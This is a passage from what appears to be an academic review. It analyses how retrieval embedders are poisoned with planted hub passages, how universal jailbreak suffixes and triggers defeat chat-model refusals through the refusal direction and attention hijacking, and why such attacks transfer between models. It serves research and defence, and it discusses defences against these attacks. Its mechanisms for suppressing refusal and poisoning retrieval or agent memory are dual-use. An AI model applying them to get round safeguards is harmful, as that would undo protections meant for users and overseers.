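The rank correlation between the second and last columns is 0.52. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this high would occur by chance about one time in ten. The trend is in the expected direction, but Arctic and Stella don't fit it. Arctic has the highest success rate, although its similarity is only 0.17.

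Arctic's result may reflect a problem with the measure rather than the hypothesis. The second column compares a message with queries, whereas *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared random texts of the same kind with each other and found unexpectedly high similarities in Arctic, as in E5. The difference may arise because Arctic's queries lie close to one another but far from its passages. A hub at the mean of the queries would then do much better than in the calculation, which assumes that queries and passages have the same mean.

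The results for copied queries are consistent with this explanation. In Arctic, passages containing a copy of the query had an average similarity of only 0.64 to it, yet they reached the top ten 90 percent of the time. Most genuine passages must therefore have had even lower similarities. If the explanation is right, the average cosine among queries would predict an attacker's success better than the average cosine over all texts.

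The third column is also a control, because copying a query into a passage targets only one input and so isn't a universal attack. In the five models from the original experiments (E5, GTR-T5, Arctic, MiniLM and aMPNet), it gives the same ranking as the last column, apart from a tie between MiniLM and aMPNet, so some of these models may be easier to mislead with any planted passage. The newer models don't follow this pattern. In Stella, copied queries worked very well, but passages for whole topics did not. The stronger attack on single queries can't show which models are easier to mislead, because it succeeded every time in all nine.

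### Vector length, query diversity and training data

Four of the nine models rank passages by dot product, so a longer vector can score higher. If a = 0.6 and a query's match has an r of 0.7, the match scores 0.81 and a hub of length 1 scores only 0.60. If the attacker can make the hub's vector 1.5 times as long, the hub scores 0.90 and outranks the match. With no limit on length, the hub could outrank every genuine passage for every query that has a positive dot product with it.

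Vector length and anisotropy reinforce each other here. When all queries share a large component, one long vector along it has a positive dot product with every query. Without that shared component, a long vector would have a positive dot product with only about half of the queries. But a second vector pointing the opposite way would cover nearly all the rest, so isotropy would protect such a model very little.

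The two most vulnerable models, Contriever and Contriever-MS, both use the dot product. In both, a single planted passage per topic succeeded for more than 99 percent of queries, and the planted passages had unusually long vectors. But the dot product alone does not make a model this vulnerable. The other two dot-product models, ANCE and mMPNet, had success rates of 29 and 25 percent, lower than those of E5 and Arctic, which use cosine.

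Ben-Tov and Sharif tested how vector length affects attacks on Contriever-MS by removing every passage whose vector was longer than the longest genuine one. They also adapted the attack to keep its vectors short. The original attack, using ten passages per topic, had succeeded for almost 100 percent of queries, but the adapted attack succeeded for 9.6 percent after filtering. Keeping the vectors short also made suitable text harder to find, which may explain part of the drop. Still, because this comparison uses the same model throughout, it is better evidence about length than comparisons between models are about anisotropy.

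The diversity of the queries also has a large effect on the success rate. In E5, ten passages succeeded for 70 percent of queries on one topic, while 100 passages succeeded for 9.5 percent of queries on all subjects. Passages made from general queries worked better on specialised collections of scientific or financial questions than on other general queries. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the queries were, and it can be very high for one topic even in a model where no universal hub works.

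Training data also affects how easy a model is to attack. Contriever-MS has the same architecture as Contriever and also uses the dot product, but it has additional training on the query collection used in these experiments. With 100 passages and queries on all subjects, the attack's success rate was 94 percent against Contriever and 54 percent against Contriever-MS. Ben-Tov and Sharif suspect that models are easier to attack on queries unlike those in their training data.

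Some attacks on retrieval don't need a hub. Li, Guo and Xu (2027), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, had a language model write three ordinary passages supporting a false answer to each question. In a search of the whole collection, at least one of the three reached the top five for 77 percent of the targeted questions. Such passages succeed because they are relevant to one question, so a more isotropic model would probably return them too.

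### How much the correlations can show

Ben-Tov and Sharif leave the question of causation to future work. Comparing E5 with MiniLM cannot settle it, because the models differ in much more than anisotropy. E5 has 12 layers, 109 million parameters and 768 dimensions, while MiniLM has 6 layers, 23 million parameters and 384 dimensions.

E5 and aMPNet are a better match. Both have 12 layers, 109 million parameters and 768 dimensions, and both average their token vectors and rank by cosine similarity. Their scores on ordinary searches are also close, at 41.8 and 39.7 percent. But an attack using one passage per topic succeeded for 43 percent of queries in E5 and 5 percent in aMPNet. Size and number of dimensions can't explain this difference, but training could, because the two models started from different pretrained networks. The training that made E5 anisotropic may also have made it easier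 to attack for reasons unrelated to anisotropy.

Wang and colleagues tested attacks on the memory of AI agents with eight embedding models and also found that vulnerability tended to rise with anisotropy. Ben-Tov and Sharif had already tested seven of those models, so this is not independent confirmation. The attack also differs from a hub because the attacker's trigger has to appear in both the query and the stored text.

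*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) extends the comparison to retrievers built from large language models. On one dataset, average cosine correlated at 0.91 with the success of planted passages. How fully the embeddings used the available dimensions also correlated positively with success on all three datasets, at 0.65, 0.62 and 0.14, although none of these correlations was statistically significant. If anisotropy in general made models vulnerable, they should have been negative. The paper describes such correlations as small-sample signals because it tested few models.

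The two measures need not conflict. Average cosine mostly reflects the offset, while the use of dimensions depends on how the variance is spread. In the hub calculation, only the offset helps the attacker. If these correlations hold up in larger samples, they would support the claim that a shared mean component makes retrieval easier to attack, which is narrower than the claim about anisotropy in general.

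The effect of a given average cosine can depend on what caused it. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) made texts longer and checked whether each query still had the same nearest neighbours. Repeating the same content made the embeddings slightly more alike and did little harm, while combining sentences with different meanings made them much more alike and badly damaged retrieval. The paper concludes that anisotropy does not necessarily harm retrieval. It did not test attacks, but its results are another reason not to predict a model's behaviour from its average cosine alone.

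Researchers could test the effect of the offset alone without training a new model. MiniLM's embeddings have almost no offset, so one could add the same vector to all of them, rescale them to length 1 and repeat the simulated perfect attack. This would raise a but leave r unchanged. If the success rate then rose to about E5's level, the offset could account for the gap between the two models. If it barely changed, something else would have to explain the gap, such as how close each model places queries to their answers.

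## Universal triggers and jailbreak suffixes within one model

A universal attack on a text-generating model has to change what the model writes after many different prompts. Researchers have proposed several explanations of how one short text can do this. Most are geometric, but few involve anisotropy.

### Triggers and regions of meaning

Subhash and colleagues conjectured that a trigger acts like a vector in the region of the attacker's target text. They tested this on the smallest GPT-2, using the trigger from Wallace and colleagues that makes the model produce racist text. They compiled ten groups of sentences, including the trigger and three variants, the text it was made to elicit, other racist text, and harmless sentences on various subjects. For each sentence, they averaged the token vectors in the final layer.

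They then used UMAP, a method designed to keep each point near its closest neighbours, to reduce these averages from 768 dimensions to between 3 and 250. The triggers were closer to the racist text than to the other groups on four measures of distance. Triggers about vaccines and the flat Earth gave similar results.

The conjecture is about what texts mean, not what they all have in common. In a perfectly isotropic model, texts on one topic could still have similar vectors, and a trigger's vector could still lie among them. So the conjecture could be true in an isotropic model and false in an anisotropic one.

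The experiment also has no control for anisotropy, although GPT-2's final layer is extremely anisotropic. Subhash and colleagues compared the vectors without first subtracting the mean. This doesn't change ordinary distances, because a shared offset m cancels out, as (x + m) − (y + m) = x − y. But a few coordinates with very large variance could still determine which sentences are neighbours. UMAP also preserves neighbourhoods better than long distances, so average distances between its clusters are hard to interpret.

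Shared vocabulary may also explain the result, because each of the three triggers contains words about its topic. The vaccine and flat-Earth triggers lay close to sentences on both sides of the argument, and the model's continuations also took both sides. A better control would be nonsense that contains the same topical words but does not elicit the target text. Subhash and colleagues came close to such a control when they put the four words of the racist trigger in all 24 possible orders and found that only six led to coherent racist text. If the conjecture is right, those six should lie closer to the target text than the other 18, but the paper does not compare them.

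### The refusal direction

Chat models allow a more precise test, because the attacker has one specific behaviour to prevent, the refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared a model's activations at the end of harmful and harmless prompts. The refusal direction v at a given layer is the difference between the two averages:

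v = average on harmful prompts − average on harmless prompts

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" covers 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and identifies a direction v in each model's activations. Erasing the component along v stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding v made it refuse harmless ones. The direction v therefore has a known effect on the output, unlike a direction chosen only because activations vary along it.

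Later work complicates this picture. According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. The directions differed, but steering along them led to the same trade-off between refusing too little and too much.

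### Which suffixes work on other requests

Ball and colleagues used the refusal direction to study why some suffixes work on many requests. For each of four chat models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, they made 10,000 suffixes, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. They tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, a total of 990,000 attempts per model. Some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes. Some suffixes also worked on many requests, and a few failed on the request they were made for but succeeded on others.

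Let a be the activation at the end of a request, and a′ the activation after adding a suffix. Ball and colleagues computed:

refusal connectivity = a · v

suffix push = a · v − a′ · v

orthogonal shift = length of the part of a′ − a at right angles to v

Connectivity measures how strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction, and push measures how much the suffix reduces this activation. They correspond roughly to the margin and the shift, respectively, in the condition for universal perturbations.

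The table shows how well each quantity predicted success on its own. The predictors are standardised, so each coefficient gives the change in the log-odds of success when the predictor rises by one standard deviation.

| Predictor | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | 0.31 | −1.54 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Suffix push | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
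| Orthogonal shift | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |

One more standard deviation of push multiplies the odds of success by about 3.6 in Llama 3.2 (a coefficient of 1.28, and e^1.28 ≈ 3.6) and by about 35 in Llama 2 (a coefficient of 3.56). This would raise a 1 percent chance of success to 3.5 percent in Llama 3.2 and 26 percent in Llama 2. For connectivity, only the coefficient for Vicuna is statistically significant.

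Ball and colleagues also combined the three predictors and their interactions in one regression, which explained 19 to 69 percent of the variance. Push had the largest coefficient in every model except Vicuna, where connectivity mattered more. The orthogonal shift had smaller effects, positive in two models and negative in the other two.

By contrast, the similarity between the new request and the one the suffix was made for explained at most 4.8 percent of the variance. A suffix tied to one region of meaning should work best on similar requests, so this is some evidence against that explanation of jailbreak suffixes. Anisotropy could have hidden a stronger relationship by distorting the cosines between activations. But Ball and colleagues also measured similarity with aMPNet, the embedding model with almost no offset in the retrieval experiments, and that measure explained at most 0.6 percent.

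The results for push need some caution because the researchers measured it just before the model begins its answer, when almost any text that makes the model comply will already have weakened the refusal signal. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) found that six kinds of jailbreak, including some written in ordinary language, all reduced activation along the refusal direction, by up to 83 percent. Push therefore describes the effect of a successful attack on the model without explaining how a short suffix produces it.

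### Why a mean offset drops out

None of these predictors depends on a mean offset. Suppose somebody adds the same vector m to every activation, with and without suffixes. Both averages in the definition of the refusal direction gain m, so their difference v stays the same. The change caused by a suffix stays the same too:

(a′ + m) − (a + m) = a′ − a

Push and orthogonal shift depend only on v and a′ − a, so the offset m changes neither. It adds m · v to refusal connectivity, but this amount is the same for every request, so standardising removes it. The regression would therefore give the same coefficients whatever the offset.

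In a two-dimensional example with v = (4, 0), a suffix moves an activation from (5, 1) to (2, 3). The push is 20 − 8 = 12, and the orthogonal shift is 2. Adding (100, 100) to both activations gives a move from (105, 101) to (102, 103), with the same push and orthogonal shift. But the cosine with v now falls only from 0.72 to 0.70, rather than from 0.98 to 0.55. Graphs of cosine similarity to the refusal direction, which are common in this research, can therefore make the same suffix look powerful in one model and weak in another.

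A mean offset therefore cannot explain why some suffixes work on more requests than others in the same model. But it might affect how easily text can push the model's activations, because an offset changes the result of normalisation. To test this, researchers would have to compare models with different offsets or change the offset in one model.

Concentrated variance is harder to rule out. Stretching the space along some directions generally changes v and both shifts. Also, v might itself be a direction of high variance. In a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the gap between the two averages alone adds a variance of |v|²/4 along v. If v is long, it will lie close to the top principal direction of that set, even if ordinary text varies little along it. Ball and colleagues' regressions do not include principal variances, so they do not settle this question.

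### Refusal in one direction or several

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, measured how concentrated refusal is in a version of OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters. The method subtracts the average harmless activation from the activation for each harmful prompt and stacks the results in a matrix. If s₁ is the largest singular value of this matrix, then:

stable rank = (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²) / s₁²

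The stable rank is 1 if all the rows lie along one line. For 60 harmful prompts, it was only about 1 to 3.

A low stable rank doesn't necessarily mean that the variance is concentrated. The average row is v, so the stable rank is also low when v is long compared with the differences between harmful prompts. For example, if |v|² equals the total variance of the harmful activations, and this variance is spread evenly over many directions, the stable rank is only about 2.

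Labunets attributes the concentration to the way refusals begin. Let r be the first token of a refusal, wᵢ the output vector of token i, and pᵢ the probability that the model gives it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the final representation is:

p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … − wᵣ

Training moves the representation against this gradient, and so towards wᵣ. If most refusals in the training data begin with the same word, training moves most representations of harmful prompts in nearly the same direction.

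To test this, Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse 40 chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens. Among copies that refused about 60 percent of the questions, more varied first tokens went with a higher stable rank and a smaller drop in refusals when the single direction v was removed. This links concentration to fragility, but only in a small model and for an attacker who can edit activations, so the link might not hold for suffixes.

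Coalson and Hong tested text attacks on models whose refusals do not depend on a single direction. They find a direction that controls refusal, remove it during training, and teach the model to refuse without it. They then find a new direction, train with both removed, and continue this way for ten rounds. Across five models and six kinds of jailbreak, the average attack success rate fell from 28.4 to 1.6 percent.

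The table shows the results for suffix attacks alone, in percent. The researchers made new suffixes against every defended model. The attack makes a separate suffix for each request, so it is not universal, but it should be harder to resist than a single suffix for all requests. The table also includes two other defences, DeepRefusal, which trains a model to refuse while its original refusal direction is randomly removed, and latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains a model to resist harmful changes to its activations.

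| Model | No defence | DeepRefusal | LAT | Coalson and Hong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.0 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 59.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.0 | 11.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 46.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

LAT does about as well without explicitly spreading refusal over several directions. Its average over all six attacks was 2.1 percent, and the difference from 1.6 percent was not statistically significant. However, models trained with LAT refused more harmless requests.

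Better evidence that the spread matters comes from a variant of the method that removes only the newest direction in each round, so the model can keep relying on earlier ones. In Gemma 2 2B, attacks succeeded about five times as often with this variant as with the full method. In Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions raised compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 97 percent with the variant, but only from 0 to 1 percent with the full method.

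Even so, the models may not use ten separate directions. In Llama 3 8B, harmful prompts activated the first five directions but hardly activated the last five, and Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds taught the model to refuse in ways that linear directions do not capture. The experiment also changed only how the model represents refusal and did not aim to make representations more isotropic. A model could spread refusal over several directions and still have a large mean offset and a few dominant coordinates.

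### How suffixes capture attention

Information from a suffix can reach the position where the answer begins only through attention. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) traced this flow, mainly in Gemma 2 2B, in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They made 1,200 suffixes, each for a single request, and tested them on 741 harmful requests. Most worked on more than 2 percent of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60 percent.

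In a chat system, a few fixed template tokens follow the user's message and mark the start of the answer. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from these tokens to the suffix, nearly all the attacks that had succeeded now failed. Blocking other routes from the suffix had much less effect. They also copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from successful attacks into failed ones, and most of these then succeeded.

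They then measured how much the suffix contributes to the last template token. If y is the output of an attention block at that token, and yₛ is the part that comes from the suffix, the suffix's dominance is:

dominance = (yₛ · y) / (y · y)

The dominance scores of all tokens add up to 1. If the suffix contributes (6, 1) and everything else contributes (2, −1), the total is (8, 0) and the suffix's dominance is 48/64, or 0.75. In the upper half of the layers, jailbreak suffixes had about 1.5 times the dominance of other added texts, including human-written jailbreak instructions. The contribution of the harmful request itself almost disappeared.

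More universal suffixes were more dominant. Across 350 suffixes, dominance in layer 20 had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the share of requests on which a suffix worked. The trend remained when Ben-Tov and colleagues measured dominance only in failed attempts, so successful attempts alone do not explain it.

Ben-Tov and colleagues found stronger evidence by intervening on the models. They ranked the connections from the user's text to the template tokens by attention weight, and cut the contributions of the top 1 percent to a tenth of their original size. The attacks' success rate fell from about 60 percent to 9 percent in Gemma 2, 16 percent in Qwen2.5 and 24 percent in Llama 3.1, while scores on ordinary tasks fell by at most about 2 percentage points. However, the suffixes came from attacks on the unmodified models, so new ones prepared against the modified models might work better.

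Subhash and colleagues had looked for a similar effect two years earlier. In a small transformer for sentiment analysis, a five-token trigger cut accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2 to 2.4 percent, but they found no conclusive evidence that it drew a disproportionate share of attention. In a text generator, the trigger's last word mainly attended to itself. Their method may have been too coarse, because attention weights do not show how much each token contributes. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) also warns against judging the importance of adversarial tokens by attention alone. The triggers may also have worked differently, because neither model was a chat model with template tokens before the answer.

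### Attention sinks and shared queries

Attention sinks may link this mechanism to uneven geometry. A suffix can only gain attention if other tokens lose it, so some of its gain may come from the sink at the first token. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that successful suffixes also reduced the contribution of the template tokens before the user's message, where the sink normally is. But a sink contributes little despite its large attention weight, so measuring contributions is a poor way to detect whether it has lost attention. Researchers could test this by measuring the attention weight on the first token with and without a suffix, then repeating the attacks on models trained to have few sinks.

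A shared component could also matter through the queries and keys that determine attention. Suppose every key contains the same vector c. All the scores for a given query q then rise by q · c, and the softmax cancels the increase. (In models that rotate queries and keys according to position, it cancels only approximately.) If every query contains c instead, the score for a token with key k becomes:

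(q + c) · k = q · k + c · k

The last term depends on the token but not on the original query. A suffix whose keys have a large component along c would therefore attract attention in every prompt. Godey and colleagues found that queries and keys drift along a shared direction during training, so anisotropy could plausibly help a universal attack in this way.

However, universal suffixes may not need general anisotropy to dominate the template tokens. The template tokens are the same in every prompt, so their queries probably have much in common even if the queries of other tokens point in all directions. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by removing only the component that queries share across all positions and checking whether universal suffixes still dominate the template tokens.

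### Refusal-escape directions

A different theory asks why an input can make a model answer a request that it still recognises as harmful. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, start from the gradient g of a signal that rises as the model moves from refusing to answering. They assume that, near a given harmful input, only changes within some subspace U affect whether the model interprets the request as harmful. The refusal-escape direction is what remains of g outside this subspace:

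R = g − (part of g inside U)

If g = (3, 4) and U is the horizontal axis, then R = (0, 4). A very small step along R makes an answer more likely without changing the harmful interpretation. If R is zero, a small change can weaken the refusal only by making the request seem less harmful.

Chen and colleagues trace R to the model's components, including normalisation, attention and residual connections, and to any mismatch at the last layer between the direction that controls refusal and the directions that represent harmfulness. They prove that removing R can conflict with keeping the model useful. The proof treats the necessary adjustments as analytic functions. If two analytic functions agree throughout a small region of a connected domain, they agree on the whole domain, so the adjustment that removes R on harmful inputs also determines the adjustment on harmless ones. If useful answers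 to harmless inputs require a different adjustment, no setting of the weights can both remove R and keep the model useful.

The theorem applies only to exact removal. Two analytic functions can be almost equal in one region and very different in another, so the theorem does not rule out making R very small on harmful inputs while keeping the model useful.

Chen and colleagues tested the theory on five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and five kinds of jailbreak. They moved gradually from each harmful request to its successful jailbreak version and found that R accounted for nearly all of the local change towards answering. The set-up guarantees this result for suffixes, because a suffix changes the input only at the added positions, and U has no component there, since it was estimated from the original request.

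The theory also explains individual jailbreaks better than universal ones, because Chen and colleagues computed a separate direction for each pair of a request and its jailbreak. For one suffix to work on many requests, the directions for those requests would have to be similar at the suffix positions, much as gradients have to be similar across inputs for a universal perturbation. Researchers could measure this similarity directly and compare it across models with different degrees of anisotropy. The definition of R does not require representations to be spread unevenly, so an isotropic model could also have refusal-escape directions.

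## Why attacks transfer between models

According to the argument from geometry, attacks transfer because different models share a dominant direction. For many pairs of models this can't be literally true. Embeddings in the smallest GPT-2 have 768 coordinates and those in Llama 2 7B have 4,096, so a direction in one model doesn't exist in the other. Even when two models have the same number of coordinates, they usually start training from different random weights, so coordinate 100 in one has no particular relation to coordinate 100 in the other. Both can have a large mean offset, but in unrelated directions.

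An attacker who uses text doesn't need a common direction in this sense. Both models receive the same text, each computes its own vectors from it, and the attack transfers if both fail in the same way. The claim should therefore be weakened to say that the same text moves each model's vectors along that model's own dominant direction, and that this movement causes the failure in both.

### How far transfer reaches

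Jailbreak suffixes transfer to some models but not others, although Zou and colleagues' success rates on commercial systems led many people to think they work on almost any model. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested new suffixes on 13 open models, making them with the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models that Zou and colleagues had used. It measured how much each suffix raised the share of harmful answers. Some suffixes worked on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. On Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and a version of Starling 7B, the average gain was zero, even though the test used the same requests the suffixes were made for.

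The developers of these three models had used preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse answers. Meade and colleagues also made suffixes directly on the six preference-optimised models in their collection, but those suffixes didn't transfer consistently either. Suffixes made on Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B, and vice versa.

However, many of these suffixes barely worked on the models they were made for. On Llama 2 13B, the average gain was 4 percentage points. Two of the three suffixes made on both Llama 2 models together produced no harmful answers from either. A suffix that fails on the model it was made for is unlikely to work on others, so these results mostly show how hard it was to find a strong suffix. Meade and colleagues don't rule out transferable suffixes. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4.

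Later results are just as uneven. Gupta and colleagues made suffixes using pairs of models that take both images and text, then tested them on 14 others. The same suffix could succeed on every request to one model and fail on every request to another. Angell (2026), a researcher at New York University, said in a talk that suffix attacks no longer work well on most current models.

Transfer between two models can also work better in one direction than the other. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes made on Llama 3.2 1B worked better on Qwen 2.5 3B than Qwen suffixes did on Llama. For suffixes going from Llama to Qwen, each additional standard deviation of push away from refusal multiplied the odds of success by about 3.8, and the overall pattern resembled that for transfer between prompts within Qwen. For suffixes going from Qwen to Llama, they found no significant predictors, probably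 because almost no attempts succeeded.

A shared direction can't explain this asymmetry by itself, because the angle between two directions is the same in either order. A simpler explanation is that some target models are more resistant than others. Suffixes made on Qwen also succeeded against Qwen far more often than suffixes made on Llama 3.2 succeeded against Llama 3.2.

### Transfer and shared representations

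*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) relates jailbreak transfer to how similarly two models represent ordinary prompts. It compares 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

To measure similarity, they gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the vector at each prompt's last token, four fifths of the way through the layers. For each prompt, they then listed the 100 other prompts with the closest vectors in that model. The similarity of two models is:

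similarity = neighbour links found in both models / neighbour links found in either model

If the two lists for a typical prompt share s entries, the similarity is s / (200 − s). A similarity of 0.5 means that about 67 of the 100 neighbours are shared, while unrelated models would have about one in common. The measure works for models with different numbers of coordinates, and rotating a model's axes doesn't change it.

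The attacks were 33 jailbreak strategies applied to 313 harmful requests, for a total of 10,329 prompts. Angell and colleagues collected ten answers to each prompt from every model, and another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for harmful, useful content. A jailbreak's strength on a model is its average score, and it succeeds if its best score is at least 0.5.

Angell and colleagues then tested how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicts its success on another. They used AUROC, which here is the probability that a jailbreak that succeeds on the target model was stronger on the source model than one that fails, so 0.5 is chance. They averaged it over both directions of transfer. No pair of very similar models had a low AUROC, while less similar pairs ranged from low to high.

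The AUROC measures how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicts whether it transfers, not how many prompts transfer. If only ten of the 10,329 prompts worked on a target, the AUROC would still be perfect as long as those ten were the strongest on the source. Averaging over both directions also hides asymmetries like the one between Llama 3.2 and Qwen.

In the talk, Angell called the correlation loose and said that similarity might be a proxy for something else. Models from one family are more similar, but they also often share training data, which could itself make them vulnerable to the same attacks. The correlation was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 are that large. Those six form 15 pairs, and three of the six are 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.

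A listener also objected that similar representations don't guarantee similar resistance to attack, since a model just before and just after refusal training would represent most prompts almost identically but refuse very different requests. The results of Meade and colleagues support this. Models trained to refuse only by imitating example answers were much easier to attack than those trained with preference optimisation, and some of the models trained only by imitation started from the same base model as Llama 2 7B Chat, which was preference-optimised.

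### Making two models more alike

To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues made models more similar through distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). They trained the student on the teacher's answers to harmless requests and on the student's own earlier refusals of harmful ones, so it never saw how the teacher responds to harmful requests.

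They distilled a teacher model into a student from a different family, for three pairs of models. With Gemma 2 27B as teacher and Qwen 2.5 14B as student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the number of shared neighbours in 100 rose from about 44 to 59. In the other two pairs, similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher in all three pairs. This was true both for the existing jailbreaks and for new suffixes made on the student before and after distillation.

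Distillation provides the best evidence that the relationship between representational similarity and transfer is causal, but it changes more than the representations. The student also learns the teacher's style and typical ways of answering, which could make the two models fail on the same prompts. Similarity levelled off early in training, and the gains in transfer did not follow the same curve. Angell and colleagues suggest this mismatch arose because they measured similarity at only one layer.

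The comparison also has a selection problem, because the researchers averaged the teacher's scores over jailbreaks that were strong on the student at the time, and that set changes with the student. If distillation made the student resist weaker attacks, the remaining ones would be stronger on average and might work better on any model. Training the same student on a different model's answers would be a useful control. If jailbreaks then worked equally well on the original teacher, the student's resemblance to that teacher could not be the cause.

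The final version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026) adds a comparison of attack types. Jailbreaks that use a persona transferred far more often than those that put the request in a cipher. The researchers conclude that natural-language attacks exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of one model. But a cipher also fails if the target can't decode it, so differences in ability could produce the same pattern. Most of the 33 strategies rewrite the request, and only a few add a computed suffix, so the study provides less evidence about universal triggers than its size suggests.

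### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

Gupta and colleagues ask why text jailbreaks often transfer between language models, while image jailbreaks mostly don't transfer between vision-language models. They argue that attacks on inputs can transfer, but attacks on internal representations can do so only if the models' representations are aligned.

Their theory starts with a network that turns an input x into a representation φ(x) and computes its output as w · φ(x). A second network uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the output weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. As in the rotation argument, the two matrices cancel, so any change to the input has exactly the same effect on both networks. Adding a vector δ to the representation does not:

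change in first network = w · δ

change in second network = w · (Qδ)

Suppose w = (1, 0), δ = (−3, 0) and Q rotates vectors by 90 degrees. The first network's output falls by 3. In the second, Qδ is (0, −3), so the output doesn't change.

Suppose Q is a random rotation in H dimensions and δ does more damage to the first network than any other vector of the same length. The share of that damage that carries over to the second network then has a mean of zero and a variance of 1/H. In 4,096 dimensions, the share is typically about 1/64, or 1.6 percent, and half the time the shift pushes the output in the opposite direction from the one the attacker intends. The chance that even 10 percent of the damage carries over is less than about 3 in a billion.

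In this example, anisotropy doesn't affect whether an input attack transfers. If Q stretches the space, one network can be far more anisotropic than the other, yet every input attack still transfers perfectly. If Q is a rotation, the two networks are equally anisotropic, but a shift that badly disrupts one barely affects the other.

However, the theory assumes that both networks compute the same function, which real models don't. It also doesn't explain why two models would respond similarly to a nonsense suffix that was in neither model's training data. The shared-representation account is an attempt to explain this. The two accounts are compatible, because two models can represent the same prompts as similar while using different axes.

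### Tests on image and language models

Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Universal image perturbations made for one network worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the others. Perturbations added to a hidden layer worked on their own network but mostly failed on the others. The exceptions were in an early layer, where the representations may not yet have diverged much.

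For language models, they used soft prompts, sequences of vectors that an attacker feeds into the model in place of token embeddings. They made universal soft prompts on eight models and tried each one on other models whose embeddings had the same number of coordinates. Almost none transferred. They then fine-tuned one Llama model with 3 billion parameters on three datasets and saved copies during training, which gave 13 closely related models. Soft prompts regularly transferred between these models.

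To compare representations, they ran 100 texts through each pair of models. They measured the average cosine between the two models' vectors for the same text. They also measured centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of dot products between texts in one model with the pattern in the other.

| Pairs of models | Average cosine between models | CKA | Transfer of soft prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
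| Fine-tuned from the same Llama model | Above 0.9 | Above 0.99 | Frequent |
| Developed independently | Below 0.05 | About 0.4 to 0.99 | Rare |

The fine-tuned models have nearly the same weights as well as similar representations, so this comparison can't show that similar representations alone are enough for attacks to transfer. The results also depend on an unstable attack. Repeating it on the same model with a different random start often gave very different success rates.

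The image experiments suggest that alignment matters after the projector, the component of a vision-language model that converts an image into vectors for the language model. At that point, no two models represented the same images alike. When Gupta and colleagues bypassed the projector and changed the projected vectors directly, using only the language model that follows, the attacks did transfer. The 2026 version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, describes the mismatch between projectors as a natural defence. Text avoids this mismatch because it enters every model as discrete tokens.

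### Could anisotropy inflate the similarity scores?

Neither study measures anisotropy. A dominant component could still have influenced their similarity scores, in ways that differ from one measure to the next.

Angell and colleagues find neighbours by ordinary distance, so a mean offset does not change their neighbour lists, but a direction of very high variance can. Suppose two models with 768 coordinates agree only on where each prompt lies along one dominant direction, and everything else is unrelated noise. If that direction holds 54 percent of the variance, two lists of 100 neighbours would share roughly 10 prompts, for a similarity of about 0.05. At 97 percent, they would share roughly 40, for a similarity of 0.25. Only extreme anisotropy could therefore produce scores like those in the study, and only if the dominant direction corresponded to the same property in both models, such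 as prompt length.

The average cosine between models is more exposed to an offset. If c₁ and c₂ are the average cosines within each model, and the models have nothing in common apart from their means, then:

average cosine between models ≈ √(c₁c₂) × cosine between the two mean vectors

Two fine-tuned copies with the same mean and an internal average cosine of 0.9 would score 0.9 even if the rest of their vectors were unrelated. The low scores for independent models are more informative. If two of them each had an internal average cosine of 0.5, they would score about 0.5 if their offsets pointed the same way, and a score below 0.05 would imply that the cosine between their offsets is below about 0.1. Unless the offsets are very small, the low scores are direct evidence that these models don't share a dominant direction in their original axes.

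CKA is the least reliable of the three. If Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of texts i and j in one model and Lᵢⱼ the same in the other, the formula that Gupta and colleagues give is:

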